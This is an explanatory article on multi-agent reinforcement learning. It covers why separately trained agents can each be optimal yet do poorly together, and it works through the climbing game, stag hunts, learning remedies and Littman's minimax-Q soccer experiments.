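# Why two separately trained reinforcement learning agents do not reliably produce optimal joint behaviour

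## What training guarantees one agent, and why the guarantee does not cover a pair

A reinforcement learning agent is a program that learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Multi-agent reinforcement learning studies settings where several agents act at once. A recurring problem in this field is that two agents can each learn to do well and then do badly together.

Two agents can perform poorly together even if each was trained correctly. A policy, meaning an agent's rule for choosing actions, can be the best possible one for the environment in which the agent learned and still work poorly with a new partner, because the agent's training partner was part of that environment.

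### One agent in an environment

The standard model of a single learner is the Markov decision process, which the textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) describes as a loop. At each time step, the agent observes the state of the environment, such as a robot's position, and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a next state, and the agent receives a numerical reward. The process is called "Markov" because the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action.

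A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the total reward the agent collects over an episode, which is one run of the task. Some tasks have no natural end, and their total reward could grow without limit, so researchers usually choose a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 and multiply a reward that arrives t steps from now by γᵗ. If no single reward exceeds R, the discounted return cannot exceed R + γR + γ²R + …, which adds up to R/(1−γ). With γ = 0.99, this limit is 100R.

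An optimal policy has the highest expected return from every state. Every finite process has at least one optimal policy that never randomises.

Albrecht and colleagues illustrate this with a Mars rover that must bring samples back to its base. The rover can drive straight down a steep slope, with an even chance of arriving (reward 10) or crashing (reward −10). It can also take a detour past two sites, losing 1 at each and running some risk of getting stuck. With γ = 0.95, the slope has an expected return of 0 and the detour 4.1, so the optimal policy takes the detour. Which policy is optimal depends on the odds on the slope. If the chance of a crash fell from one in two to one in twenty, the slope's expected return would rise to 9 and the detour would be the worse choice.

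Several learning algorithms provably find an optimal policy without knowing the transition probabilities in advance. The proofs require the agent to keep trying every action in every state indefinitely, and its updates to shrink at a suitable rate. Real training is finite, so it only approximates these conditions. The proofs also require the transition probabilities and rewards to stay the same during learning, which is easy to overlook because it is part of the definition of the process. The learned policy is optimal only for the process it was trained on.

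### A second agent

A Markov game (game theorists say "stochastic game") extends the model to several agents. With two agents, both observe the state and choose their actions at the same time. The next state depends on both actions, and so does each agent's own reward.

Suppose now that agent 2 follows a policy π₂ that never changes. For agent 1, the choices of agent 2 are then one more source of chance, like the condition of the slope. The probability that action a₁ in state s leads to state s′ is an average over everything agent 2 might do:

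P₁(s′ | s, a₁) = Σ π₂(a₂ | s) · P(s′ | s, a₁, a₂), summed over the actions a₂ of agent 2.

Agent 1's reward averages in the same way. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) explains that these averages define an ordinary Markov decision process. Its optimal policy is a best response to π₂, meaning a policy that earns agent 1 the highest return against π₂. The result extends to a partner with a finite memory. If agent 1 cannot observe that memory, its problem is harder because part of the state is hidden, but it is still a single-agent problem.

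The stag hunt, a standard two-player game, illustrates the dependence on π₂. Each hunter chooses stag or hare. A hunter who chooses hare receives a reward of 3 whatever the other does. A hunter who chooses stag receives 4 if the other also chooses stag, and 1 if not. Stag is therefore optimal with a partner who always chooses stag, and hare is optimal with a partner who always chooses hare. A learner trained with one of these partners would have a valid proof of optimality for that partner, but would choose wrongly with the other.

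### Equilibrium and joint optimum

A pair of policies can be judged by two standards, Nash equilibrium and joint optimality. A pair is a Nash equilibrium if each policy is a best response to the other, so that neither agent can gain by changing its policy alone. A pair is jointly optimal if it has the highest shared return or, where the rewards differ, the highest sum of returns. How the two standards relate depends on the class of game.

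| Class of game | The agents' rewards | Is a jointly optimal pair always an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| Common-payoff | Identical | Yes |
| Zero-sum | Exactly opposed | No. The returns of every pair sum to zero, so every pair counts as jointly optimal |
| General-sum | Unrestricted | No. The prisoner's dilemma is a counterexample |

In a common-payoff game, every jointly optimal pair of policies is an equilibrium. If it were not, one agent could raise its own return by changing only its own policy. Since both agents have the same return, the shared return would then rise above its maximum, which is impossible.

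An equilibrium is not necessarily optimal. In an equilibrium, neither agent can improve the result by changing its behaviour alone, but the two might improve it by changing together. For example, a game might give each agent a reward of 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and 0 if their choices differ. Both choosing B is an equilibrium, because if only one agent switches to A, the reward for each falls from 1 to 0. Yet each agent gets only half the reward it would get if both chose A. When a game has several equilibria, the problem of which one the agents reach is called equilibrium selection.

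In the prisoner's dilemma, a general-sum game, individually optimal policies produce the lowest joint return. Each agent either cooperates or defects. Each receives a reward of 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect; if only one defects, it receives 5 and its partner 0. Defecting is the best response to either action, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium. Each agent's policy is then optimal whatever its partner does, which is as strong a guarantee as a single agent could have, but their returns sum to only 2, compared with 6 for mutual cooperation.

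### The argument in steps

With these definitions the general argument runs as follows.

1. Reinforcement learning, where it succeeds, finds a policy with the highest return in one particular decision process.
2. When another agent acts in the environment, its policy helps to determine the transition probabilities and rewards of that process.
3. The most that such training can guarantee agent 1 is therefore a best response to the policy that agent 2 followed during training.
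4. A best response to one policy of agent 2 need not be a best response to another.
5. After training, agent 1 may meet a policy that differs from the one it trained with, and the guarantee then no longer applies.
6. Even if each agent does hold a best response to the other, the pair is only an equilibrium, and an equilibrium need not be jointly optimal.

Steps 5 and 6 are independent of each other. A pair can fail because one agent's partner changed, but the original pair can also fail because training led both agents to an inferior equilibrium.

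The smallest example of a failure at step 5 has one state, one time step and two actions. Two agents each go left or right. Both earn 1 if they go the same way and 0 if they do not. In training run A, two agents learn together and settle on left. In training run B, two other agents learn together and settle on right. Now put every agent with every possible partner:

| | Partner from run A | Partner from run B |
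|---|---|---|
| Agent from run A | 1 | 0 |
| Agent from run B | 0 | 1 |

The scores of 1 are self-play scores: the agents play with partners from their own run. The scores of 0 are cross-play scores, with partners from the other run. Both original pairs are jointly optimal, both are equilibria, and all four agents hold a best response to the partner they trained with. No amount of further training within either run would change anything, because there is nothing left to improve there. "Both go left" and "both go right" are conventions, and each works only if both agents follow it. (The game has a third equilibrium, in which both agents toss a coin and earn ½ on average. Neither can gain alone, since against a coin-tosser left and right pay the same.)

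A single controller that chose both actions would not have this problem. Garrido-Merchán shows that a common-payoff Markov game with a fully visible state has the same highest value as a Markov decision process in which one controller picks the joint action. He adds that this equivalence covers the value and does not give separate agents a way to choose among several optimal joint actions. In one method that Albrecht and colleagues describe, separate agents can execute the controller's plan because each holds an identical copy of the joint policy, works out the whole joint action in each state, and performs its own part. Runs A and B in effect produced two different plans, and the mixed pair combines one agent's part from each.

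The example depends on left and right being equally good. If going left together gave a reward of 2 and going right together still gave 1, there would be only one jointly optimal pair of actions, and any two runs that reached it would produce interchangeable agents. More generally, in a common-payoff game with a fully visible state, if every state has exactly one optimal joint action, agents from runs that reached the optimum will play optimally together. Agents from different runs can therefore fail together in such games only if some state has several optimal joint actions or at least one run stopped short of the optimum. Neither condition is unusual. Many tasks contain arbitrary choices that matter only because the partners' choices must match.

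Adapting to a partner during play can repair a mismatch, but how an agent adapts can itself be a convention that differs between runs. If the left-right game repeats and the agents see each other's moves, an agent from run B could copy its partner's last move. This loses only one round against a partner that always goes left. But if one copier starts left and another starts right, they swap sides every round and never match. An agent that randomises until the first match and then stays put does better when paired with another agent that does the same.

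High returns during training do not remove the problem either, because a return depends on both agents' policies. Garrido-Merchán gives a zero-sum game that alternates between two states, with γ = 0.9. In the first state, the row agent wins 1 if the two actions match and loses 1 if they do not. In the other, its first action yields 0 or 3 and its second yields 2 or −1, depending on the column agent's choice. He fixes one policy for each agent and calculates that the row agent earns 6.71 starting from the first state. Against a best-responding opponent, the best row policy would earn 4.74, but the row policy in the example, which plays its first action 80% of the time in both states, would earn about −1.26. The figure of 6.71 is correct for this pair, but much of it comes from the column agent's weakness.

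### Three meanings of "separately trained"

People use the phrase "separately trained" for at least three situations, and the single-agent guarantee breaks at a different point in each.

In independent learning, two agents learn in the same environment with separate algorithms. Each learns only from its own observations, actions and rewards, and treats the other as part of the environment. Because the agents practise together, in the left-right game they can find out whether they matched and settle on a side. But the averages that define agent 1's decision process change whenever agent 2 updates its policy, so the single-agent convergence proof no longer applies. Even if both agents converge, they may reach an inferior equilibrium.

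Agents may also come from different training runs and meet only afterwards, as in the mixed pair above. By the end of each run, the partner's policy may have stopped changing, and each agent may have learned a true best response to it. With a new partner, the agent's policy is no longer guaranteed to be a best response. The difference between self-play and cross-play scores measures the lost reward, which in some experiments has been a large part of the total.

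Finally, an agent may train with no other learner present, either alone or among participants that follow fixed scripts. The single-agent guarantee then holds fully, but only for that environment. Two robots that each learned the shortest route through an empty warehouse have optimal policies for that setting, but neither has any experience of giving way if their routes cross in a narrow aisle. Training with a scripted partner does not always help. In the left-right game, a scripted partner that tosses a coin makes left and right equally good, so every policy is optimal and training may return any of them. Two agents trained this way can each be optimal with the scripted partner and still earn 0 together.

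### What survives a change of partner

Something does remain of the guarantee if the new partner behaves almost like the old one. Assume that agent 1 keeps its policy, that both partners choose their actions from the current state alone, and that agent 1's rewards lie between 0 and R. Measure the difference between the partners by total variation: in a given state, this is half the sum of the absolute differences between their action probabilities. If it is at most ε in every state, the value of agent 1's policy changes by at most

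εR/(1−γ)².

The derivation uses the Bellman equation, in which the value of a state equals the expected immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. Let D be the largest difference, over all states, between the value of agent 1's policy with the old partner and its value with the new one. Two effects contribute to D.

- The new partner may act differently in the current step. Whatever the two agents do, the reward now plus the discounted value of what follows lies between 0 and R/(1−γ). Moving at most ε of probability between outcomes in that range changes the average by at most εR/(1−γ).
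- The new partner may also act differently in later steps. From the next state onwards the difference is again at most D, and discounting reduces it to γD.

Together these give D ≤ εR/(1−γ) + γD. Subtracting γD from both sides and dividing by 1−γ gives the bound. One factor of 1/(1−γ) reflects how much a single different action can reduce the return, and the other reflects the number of steps at which one can occur.

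The bound also limits how far agent 1 can fall short of the best response to its new partner. The value of its old policy can drop by at most the bound, and the value of any other policy can rise by at most the same amount, so the shortfall is at most 2εR/(1−γ)².

The left-right game has one step, so γ can be set to 0, and with R = 1 the bound is ε. If an agent from run A has a new partner that goes left 95% of the time, the bound is 0.05, and the agent loses exactly that much. With a partner from run B, ε and the loss are both 1.

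For long tasks, however, the bound can be too loose to be useful. If γ = 0.99 and the new partner differs from the old one in only one percent of its choices (ε = 0.01), the bound is 0.01 × R/0.0001, or 100R. This is also the largest return that any policy could earn, so the bound does not rule out losing the entire return. The same is true whenever ε is at least 1−γ.

That is partly a weakness of the proof. Comparing the two partners only up to the first step at which their actions differ lowers the worst possible loss for these numbers to about half the ceiling, and some games reach that loss. Suppose that agent 1 earns R at every step as long as its partner presses the correct button, and that one wrong press ends all reward from that step on. With a partner that never errs, the return is 100R. With a partner that errs with probability 0.01 at each step, the value V satisfies V = 0.99(R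 + 0.99V), which gives about 49.7R, so a one-percent change in the partner roughly halves the return even though agent 1 has not changed.

Applying the bound also requires knowing ε, which cannot be determined from the training returns. Runs A and B have identical returns, but their policies differ by the maximum amount, ε = 1. Anyone relying on two partners being similar has to compare their action probabilities state by state, including in states that the new pair will reach but the old pairs never did.

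## The climbing game: two learners with one shared reward settle for less

Two agents that learn together and share every reward can settle on best responses to each other and still do well below the best result available to them. The standard small example is the climbing game, from *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998). In each of many rounds, agent A chooses a0, a1 or a2 while agent B chooses b0, b1 or b2, and both receive the number in the matching cell of the reward table.

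| | a0 | a1 | a2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| b0 | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| b1 | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| b2 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The best joint action is (a0, b0), worth 11. The pair (a1, b1) is worth 7 and is also a Nash equilibrium, because if either agent switches actions alone, the reward is at most 6. Only one joint action is optimal, so the agents do not have to choose between equally good conventions. But they do not know the table and must estimate it from the rewards they receive.

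### What each action appears to be worth

Claus and Boutilier's agents use Q-learning, a standard single-agent algorithm. For each of its actions an agent stores a Q-value, its current estimate of what the action pays. After playing action a and receiving reward r, it updates

Q(a) ← Q(a) + α(r − Q(a)),

where the learning rate α lies between 0 and 1. (In a task with several states, the discounted value of the next state is added to r.) The agent then picks its next action with probability proportional to e^(Q(a)/T). At a high temperature T the choice is nearly random. As T falls, the agent concentrates on the action with the highest Q-value.

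An independent learner does not record what its partner did, so its Q-value for an action approaches the average reward over the partner's choices. Early in training the partner acts almost at random, so each of the action's three possible rewards has a weight of about one third in that average.

| A's action | Average reward | B's action | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| a0 | (11 − 30 + 0)/3 = −6.33 | b0 | (11 − 30 + 0)/3 = −6.33 |
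| a1 | (−30 + 7 + 0)/3 = −7.67 | b1 | (−30 + 7 + 6)/3 = −5.67 |
| a2 | (0 + 6 + 5)/3 = 3.67 | b2 | (0 + 0 + 5)/3 = 1.67 |

B estimates that b0, its part of the best joint action, is its worst action. A estimates that a0 is its second worst, only slightly better than a1. Both estimates are correct. Against a random partner, a0 loses 6.33 on average, because A gets the 11 only when B happens to choose b0.

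B would have to change its behaviour a great deal to reverse this ranking. If B splits its other choices evenly between b1 and b2, a0 becomes A's best action only when B plays b0 more than 65% of the time. B has no reason to play b0 that often, because b0 is just as poor a choice for B until A plays a0 about 61% of the time.

### The path to 7

As the temperature falls, two independent Q-learners typically move through the table as follows.

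1. Both act nearly at random and arrive at the averages above.
2. Both shift to the action with the highest average, which gives (a2, b2) and a reward of 5.
3. With A now mostly playing a2, B's Q-values move towards the entries in that column: 0 for b0, 6 for b1 and 5 for b2. B switches to b1, and the reward rises to 6.
4. With B mostly playing b1, A's Q-values move towards −30, 7 and 6. A switches to a1, and the reward rises to 7.
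5. Neither agent can now gain by a change of its own. Reaching (a0, b0) would take a switch by both in the same round, and an agent that switches alone turns a reward of 7 into −30.

The run that Claus and Boutilier plot over 2,500 rounds follows this route. The last two moves are slow because each gains only one point, which the partner's exploration can easily cancel. If A explores a0 and a1 equally often, B does better with b1 than with b2 only when A explores in fewer than 8% of rounds. Likewise, A does better by switching to a1 only when B explores in fewer than about 5% of rounds.

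In a common-payoff game, every best response raises the shared reward, so a sequence of such moves cannot cycle and must end at an equilibrium, but not necessarily the one with the highest reward. In a similar game from Garrido-Merchán, the equilibria are worth 10, 6 and 4. The cautious pair of actions is the equilibrium worth 4, so learners that start there stay there, because neither can raise the reward by changing only its own action.

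Random variation in early play sometimes leads the agents to the optimum. In *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012) ran the climbing game 500 times with independent Q-learners and the best exploration schedule they could find. The agents ended at the best joint action in 16% of trials.

### Does it help to see the partner's actions?

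One response is to let each agent observe the other's actions. Claus and Boutilier call such an agent a joint-action learner. It keeps a Q-value for every combination of actions and counts how often its partner has chosen each action. It values each of its own actions by averaging the Q-values of the combinations that include it, weighted by those frequencies.

They compared the two kinds of learner in a simpler game, where the agents receive 10 if their choices match and 0 if not. Over 100 trials of 50 rounds, both kinds learned to match, and joint-action learners did so only somewhat faster. The difference was small because joint-action learners still choose by averaging each action's reward over what they expect the other agent to do. In the climbing game, a joint-action learner can know that (a0, b0) yields 11, but if it believes that B plays its three actions equally often, it still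 values a0 at −6.33. An independent learner reaches the same value without seeing B's actions.

Their penalty game shows how the outcome depends on the cost of a mismatch, a number k of zero or less.

| | a0 | a1 | a2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| b0 | 10 | 0 | k |
| b1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| b2 | k | 0 | 10 |

Against a random partner, a0 and a2 each average (10 + k)/3, and a1 averages 2/3. The safe action, a1, therefore has the highest average when k is below −8. With k = −100, a0 and a2 average −30, while a1 still averages 0.67. Claus and Boutilier varied k between 0 and −100, with 100 trials per setting, and found that joint-action learners became less likely to reach either equilibrium worth 10 as the penalty grew. They report the same general pattern for independent learners.

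The exploration schedule matters as much as the payoffs. Matignon and colleagues fixed k at −100, started independent Q-learners at a temperature of 5,000, and multiplied the temperature by a constant after each of 3,000 rounds.

| Temperature multiplier per round | Trials ending at a best joint action |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0% |
| 0.99 | 61.7% |
| 0.995 | 84% |
| 0.997 | 96.6% |
| 0.998 | 73.4% |

With a multiplier of 0.9, the temperature drops below 1 after about 80 rounds, and the agents are committed to whatever looked good by then. Slower cooling probably helps because small imbalances have time to grow. If A starts to choose a0 more often, b0 becomes better for B and b2 becomes worse, so B shifts towards b0, which makes a0 better for A. At 0.998, the temperature is still about 12 when the trial ends, so the agents may not have finished learning. A designer who did not already know the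 best joint action would have little to guide the choice between these settings.

The penalty game also has two equally good optima. If A comes from a run that settled on (a0, b0) and B from one that settled on (a2, b2), together they play (a0, b2) and receive the penalty k. The same problem occurs on a larger scale in the card game Hanabi.

### A target that moves while the agent learns

In the climbing game, the correct value of b0 for agent B depends on agent A's policy. It is −6.33 while A acts at random, 0 once A prefers a2, and −30 once A prefers a1, and it would be 11 if A ever settled on a0. The payoff table stays the same, but A changes its policy in response to B, so the value B is estimating changes too. Researchers call this non-stationarity.

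Watkins and Dayan's convergence proof for Q-learning assumes an unchanging environment, so it does not hold when the partner is also learning. Old samples come from a policy the partner no longer follows. The shrinking learning rate that the proof requires then becomes a handicap, because each new observation corrects an outdated estimate by less. Garrido-Merchán points out that the same problem affects systems that store past experience and train on it repeatedly, since the stored data came from a pair of policies the agents no longer use.

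Learning can still settle without the proof. For repeated common-payoff games, Claus and Boutilier state that the probability that the agents are playing a deterministic equilibrium approaches one, for both independent and joint-action learners. This requires exploration to fade in the limit, in addition to the usual single-agent conditions. Their supporting argument is informal, and they warn that fading exploration can make each switch to a better action take very long. The result also allows convergence to any equilibrium, including the one worth 7.

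Recent experiments show that independent Q-learners can coordinate less well than agents acting at random. In *The Coordination Gap*, Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues (2026) had agents race repeatedly for a single prize of 100. With two agents, a sole winner gets the prize and a tie earns nothing, so a fair and efficient solution is to take turns. On the main measure of alternation, where perfect turn-taking scores 1, agents acting at random scored 0.486. Trained Q-learners that could remember who won the previous race scored 0.322, and they also scored below random agents in groups of three, five, eight and ten. A version with neural networks did no better in the one setting tested, which had three agents.

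Each of these agents pursues its own reward, and the measure depends on the order in which they win. The pair loses no total reward if one agent wins every race, so a low score is evidence that the agents fail to take turns, not that their joint return is low. Papadopoulos and colleagues also decline to extend the finding to other learning algorithms.

### Three causes of failure and a sufficient condition

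Fulda and Ventura, in *Predicting and Preventing Coordination Problems in Cooperative Q-learning Systems*, sort such failures into three causes.

- Poor individual behaviour: an agent has not learned a best response to what the others do.
- Action shadowing: an agent's individually best action rules out the joint action that would pay it most.
- Equilibrium selection, in a narrower sense than usual: several joint actions are optimal, and the agents must pick the same one.

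They prove that if all three are absent, the joint policy is optimal. The theorem covers cooperative systems, meaning those where any joint action that is best for one agent is best for all. If nothing is shadowed, each agent's chosen action belongs to some optimal joint action. If there is also only one optimal joint action, the agents must all be playing their parts of it.

At (a1, b1) in the climbing game, each agent is playing a best response to the other and there is only one optimum, so shadowing is the only cause present. Every outcome that includes a1 gives a reward of 7 or less, while (a0, b0) gives 11. In the penalty game, the equilibrium with a reward of 2 involves both shadowing and the selection problem. The left-right game has only the selection problem.

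The theorem is more useful for diagnosing a failure than for predicting one. Its conditions nearly restate its conclusion, and whether an action is shadowed depends on the partner's behaviour, which the designer usually learns only by training the agents. The theorem does show that a remedy has to address something other than poor individual behaviour, which more training can repair but which is absent at (a1, b1).

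### The stag hunt: why noise favours the safer equilibrium

Fulda and Ventura's definition of a cooperative system also covers the stag hunt, even though each hunter has its own reward. With the rewards used earlier (4 for stag together, 1 for stag alone, 3 for hare), if the partner chooses stag with probability p, choosing stag gives an expected reward of 4p + (1 − p). This exceeds the reward of 3 for hare only when p is above two thirds. Both choosing stag is the better equilibrium, but both choosing hare is the risk-dominant one, meaning here that hare is the best response to a partner who is equally likely to choose either.

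Garrido-Merchán works out what happens when exploration never stops. In his model, log-linear learning, one agent at a time reconsiders its action and picks each option with probability proportional to e^(β × payoff), given its partner's current action. A larger β means fewer mistakes.

| β | Time with both on stag | Time with both on hare |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25.9% | 42.7% |
| 2 | 11.5% | 85.3% |
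| 10 | 0.005% | 99.995% |

A mistake lowers the reward by 1 when both agents hunt stag and by 2 when both hunt hare. At β = 2, an agent that reconsiders its choice switches away from stag with a probability of about 12% in the first case, and away from hare with a probability of about 2% in the second. As mistakes become rarer, the first probability grows relative to the second, and the pair spends nearly all its time hunting hare.

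This result depends on the hunters having separate rewards. If each hunter received the sum of both rewards (8 for two stags, 6 for two hares and 4 for a split), the same rule would favour stag in the long run. It would also favour (a0, b0) in the climbing game, but the agents could take a very long time to get there, because every route from the cell worth 7 to the cell worth 11 that changes one agent's action at a time passes through a cell worth 0 or less. The noisy agents in this model compare exact payoffs against the partner's current action. Q-learners average over the partner's past actions, which is why they fail in the climbing game even though they share every reward.

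Policy gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly to raise the expected return, have a similar difficulty. *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2021) analyses stag hunts in which two agents receive 4 each if both hunt stag, and an agent that hunts stag alone receives a penalty c. An agent that hunts hare receives 3 if its partner hunts stag and 1 if its partner also hunts hare. With c = −20, an agent's gradient points towards stag only if its partner already chooses stag more than 21/22 of the time. If both agents start below that threshold, both drift to hare. For starting probabilities drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the chance of reaching the stag equilibrium is therefore at most 1 − (21/22)², or about 9%. With c = −100, the limit is 2%. In experiments with proximal policy optimisation, a widely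 used policy gradient algorithm, the agents rarely reached the stag equilibrium, and did so less often as the penalty grew.

Such learners do converge, and a theorem proves this for one family of games, called Markov potential games. In these games, when one agent alone changes its policy, its return changes by exactly as much as a single function Φ of both policies. Each agent's gradient step on its own return is therefore also a gradient step on Φ. Garrido-Merchán cites a 2022 result by Leonardos and colleagues that independent policy gradient reaches a Nash equilibrium in these games. Every common-payoff game belongs to the family, with Φ equal to the shared return. In the climbing game, the outcomes worth 7 and 11 are both Nash equilibria, so the theorem allows the agents to converge to either. In the first stag hunt above, Φ is highest when both choose hare.

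### Remedies that change what an agent counts as evidence

The average misleads because it includes losses that the partner caused by exploring. Optimistic learning, which Lauer and Riedmiller introduced in 2000 as distributed Q-learning, ignores those losses. An agent raises a Q-value after a better result and never lowers it. In the climbing game A's estimates become 11, 7 and 6, B's become 11, 7 and 5, and both agents choose correctly. To avoid a mismatch when there are several optima, each agent also keeps its current action until it finds a strictly better one. Matignon and colleagues report a proof that this method finds an optimal joint policy in common-payoff Markov games with deterministic transitions and rewards. The guarantee does not extend to random transitions or rewards. If (a1, b1) gave 14 or 0 with equal probability instead of always giving 7, an optimistic agent's estimate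 for a1 would rise to 14 and stay there, so the agent would prefer a1 to a0.

Hysteretic learning is a compromise that uses a larger learning rate when a result is better than expected and a smaller one when it is worse. If the smaller rate is a tenth of the larger, A's estimates against a random partner settle around 6.7 for a0, 3.3 for a1 and 5.4 for a2, so a0 ranks highest. This happens only if the ratio of the smaller rate to the larger is below one seventh. Lenient learning makes an agent less optimistic over time. The agent ignores poor results while it has little experience of an action, then gradually starts to count them. Matignon and colleagues describe lenient learning as hard to tune and proposed only for single-state games. They cite no general guarantee of optimality for either method.

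They did test hysteretic learning and recursive FMQ, which moves each estimate between the average and the maximum according to how often the maximum occurs.

| Method | Climbing game | One random payoff | All payoffs random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent Q-learning | 16% | not tested | not tested |
| Optimistic | 100% | 7% | not tested |
| Hysteretic | 100% | 82% | 0% |
| Recursive FMQ | 100% | 100% | 58% |

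Each figure is the share of 500 trials that ended at the best joint action, with settings tuned separately for each method. The figures fall as the rewards become noisier because an agent that sees only its own reward cannot easily tell whether a low reward came from noise or from its partner trying a different action.

### Remedies that use both agents' actions

Agents that can observe each other's actions can estimate what their partner will do. Claus and Boutilier tried joint-action learners that value each action by its best possible outcome, weighted by the estimated chance that the partner will play the matching action. In preliminary runs of the penalty game, these agents reached an equilibrium worth 10 every time. Without the weighting they did poorly, because two optimistic agents could aim at different optima.

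Optimal adaptive learning, published by Wang and Sandholm in 2002, is a method based on this idea. Each agent learns the joint payoffs and replaces them with a simplified table that has 1 for every optimal joint action and 0 elsewhere. This removes the penalties, so the agents only have to settle on the same optimal joint action. They do this by responding to random samples of their recent joint play, and the randomness breaks ties. Wang and Sandholm proved that in common-payoff Markov games the agents converge to a jointly optimal equilibrium with probability one. The proof requires both agents to observe the state and each other's actions and to follow the same procedure, so it does not cover an agent trained elsewhere by another method.

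Tang and colleagues instead alter a game's rewards at random many times, train a pair of agents on each altered version, test every pair on the original game and keep the best. For the stag hunt, they prove that N runs find the better equilibrium with probability at least 1 − 0.6^N, which is over 99% for ten runs. For larger games, their evidence is experimental. The method needs a designer who controls both agents' rewards and can select the agents as a pair.

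The most direct remedy is to train both agents with one central learner that treats (a0, b0) as a single action. With no other learner present, the target stays still and the ordinary Q-learning guarantee applies to the joint policy. But one learner must then control everything during training, and each added agent multiplies the number of joint actions. In an example from Matignon and colleagues, seven agents have six actions each. Independent learners store 42 values per state in total, while a joint table needs 6⁷, or 279,936.

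Many practical systems therefore centralise only part of the training, and the guarantee does not automatically carry over. One common design gives separately learning agents a shared critic, which estimates the value of their joint actions. Garrido-Merchán notes that the critic's target is fixed only while the joint policy is fixed, and that policy keeps changing during training. Another design calculates the joint value from one value per agent, under the rule that raising an agent's value can never lower the joint value. Each agent can then find its part of the best joint action by itself. Some payoff tables cannot be written in this form, however much data the agents collect. The climbing game's table is one of these, because a0 is better than a1 when B plays b0 and worse when B plays b1.

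## A soccer game: training towards an equilibrium when interests are opposed

In a two-player zero-sum game, one agent's gain is the other's loss, so the agents have no shared optimum. Each can instead aim for the highest return it can guarantee against any opponent. Littman (1994), in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, introduced minimax-Q, an algorithm designed to learn how to do this, and tested it on a small soccer game.

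Two players occupy different squares of a 4 × 5 grid, and one of them has the ball. On each turn, both players choose simultaneously to move north, south, east or west or to stand still, and the game carries out the two moves in random order. A player that tries to enter the other's square stays where it is, and the other player gets the ball. A player scores one point by carrying the ball into the correct goal. Both players then return to their starting squares, and one of them gets the ball at random. The discount factor is 0.9, so earlier goals are worth more.

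A defender wins the ball by standing in the attacker's way, so it can forever stop an attacker that always makes the same move in a given position. Littman shows a position where the attacker can guarantee an opening only by choosing at random between standing still and moving south. A single agent in a Markov decision process never needs to randomise in this way.

### How minimax-Q works

Unlike ordinary Q-learning, minimax-Q stores a separate value Q(s, a, o) for each opponent's action o, as well as for each state s and own action a. After a reward r and a move to state s′, it updates

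Q(s, a, o) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a, o) + α (r + γV(s′)).

In Q-learning, V(s′) would be the value of the best action in s′. In minimax-Q, it is the best average that the agent can guarantee there, whatever the opponent does:

V(s) = max over π of min over o of Σ π(a) Q(s, a, o), summed over the agent's actions a.

To find it, the algorithm solves a small linear programme, which maximises a linear quantity under linear constraints. It chooses action probabilities π(a) to make v as large as possible, subject to Σ π(a) Q(s, a, o) ≥ v for every opposing action o. In the soccer game, each state has five probabilities and five inequalities. The solution gives both the value V(s) = v and the agent's policy in that state.

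Rock-paper-scissors has only one state, so the programme can be solved by hand. A win pays 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. If the agent plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s, the constraints are

- against rock: p − s ≥ v
- against paper: s − r ≥ v
- against scissors: r − p ≥ v.

Adding the three constraints gives 0 ≥ 3v, so v cannot exceed 0. With v = 0, the constraints become p ≥ s ≥ r ≥ p, so each probability is one third.

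This construction removes the moving target that the learners faced in the climbing game. The correct value of Q(s, a, o) depends on the rules and on the best value the agent can guarantee from the next state onwards, not on the opponent's current policy. An opponent that is still learning affects which entries the agent updates, but not the values those entries should approach.

Littman had no proof in 1994 that minimax-Q converges. He recalls in *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"* that he later worked out sufficient conditions with Csaba Szepesvári. Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2003) summarise the result in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning: a critical survey*: minimax-Q converges to the correct values in any zero-sum game, under the usual conditions of endless exploration and suitable learning rates.

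### Four policies and their challengers

Littman trained four policies for one million steps each, two with minimax-Q and two with Q-learning. For each algorithm, one learner faced a player that moved at random and the other faced a second learner of the same kind. He then froze all four policies and tested each over 100,000 steps against three opponents:

- a player that moved at random
- a hand-built player with fixed rules for scoring and blocking
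- a challenger, which he produced by training a new Q-learner against that one frozen policy.

Each cell gives the share of decided games that the policy won, with the number of decided games in brackets.

| Algorithm and training opponent | Random player | Hand-built player | Own challenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-Q, random player | 99.3% (6,500) | 48.1% (4,300) | 35.0% (4,300) |
| Minimax-Q, minimax-Q learner | 99.3% (7,200) | 53.7% (5,300) | 37.5% (4,400) |
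| Q-learning, random player | 99.4% (11,300) | 26.1% (14,300) | 0.0% (5,500) |
| Q-learning, Q-learner | 99.5% (8,600) | 76.3% (3,300) | 0.0% (1,200) |

All four policies beat the random player almost every time. The Q-learner trained against the random player also finished far more games than the others, as expected of a policy fitted to that opponent.

Results against the hand-built player depended heavily on luck. Littman found that the Q-learner with the 76.3% result had by chance learned a perfect defence against this particular opponent, while the other Q-learner had settled on an unsuitable strategy. He writes that a slightly different opponent would have reversed the two results.

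Neither Q-learning policy scored a goal against the challengers, a weakness the other tests had not revealed. Q-learning is designed to find one best action per state, and in this game every attack without randomness has a perfect defence.

The minimax-Q policies did better but fell short of the 50% that an equilibrium policy should reach against its strongest opponent. Littman attributes the shortfall to incomplete learning. He describes the better policy as only barely beatable, although it lost five of every eight decided games.

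The percentages also overstate the difference between the minimax-Q policies and the Q-learner that trained with another Q-learner. That Q-learner never scored, but it conceded only about 1,200 goals, while the two minimax-Q policies conceded about 1,300 and 1,100 more goals than they scored. All three therefore did about equally badly on goal difference against their challengers. Only the Q-learner trained against a random opponent, which conceded 5,500 goals, did far worse. The experiment clearly shows that Q-learning's attack was predictable, but it is weaker evidence that a million steps of minimax-Q had produced a policy much closer to equilibrium.

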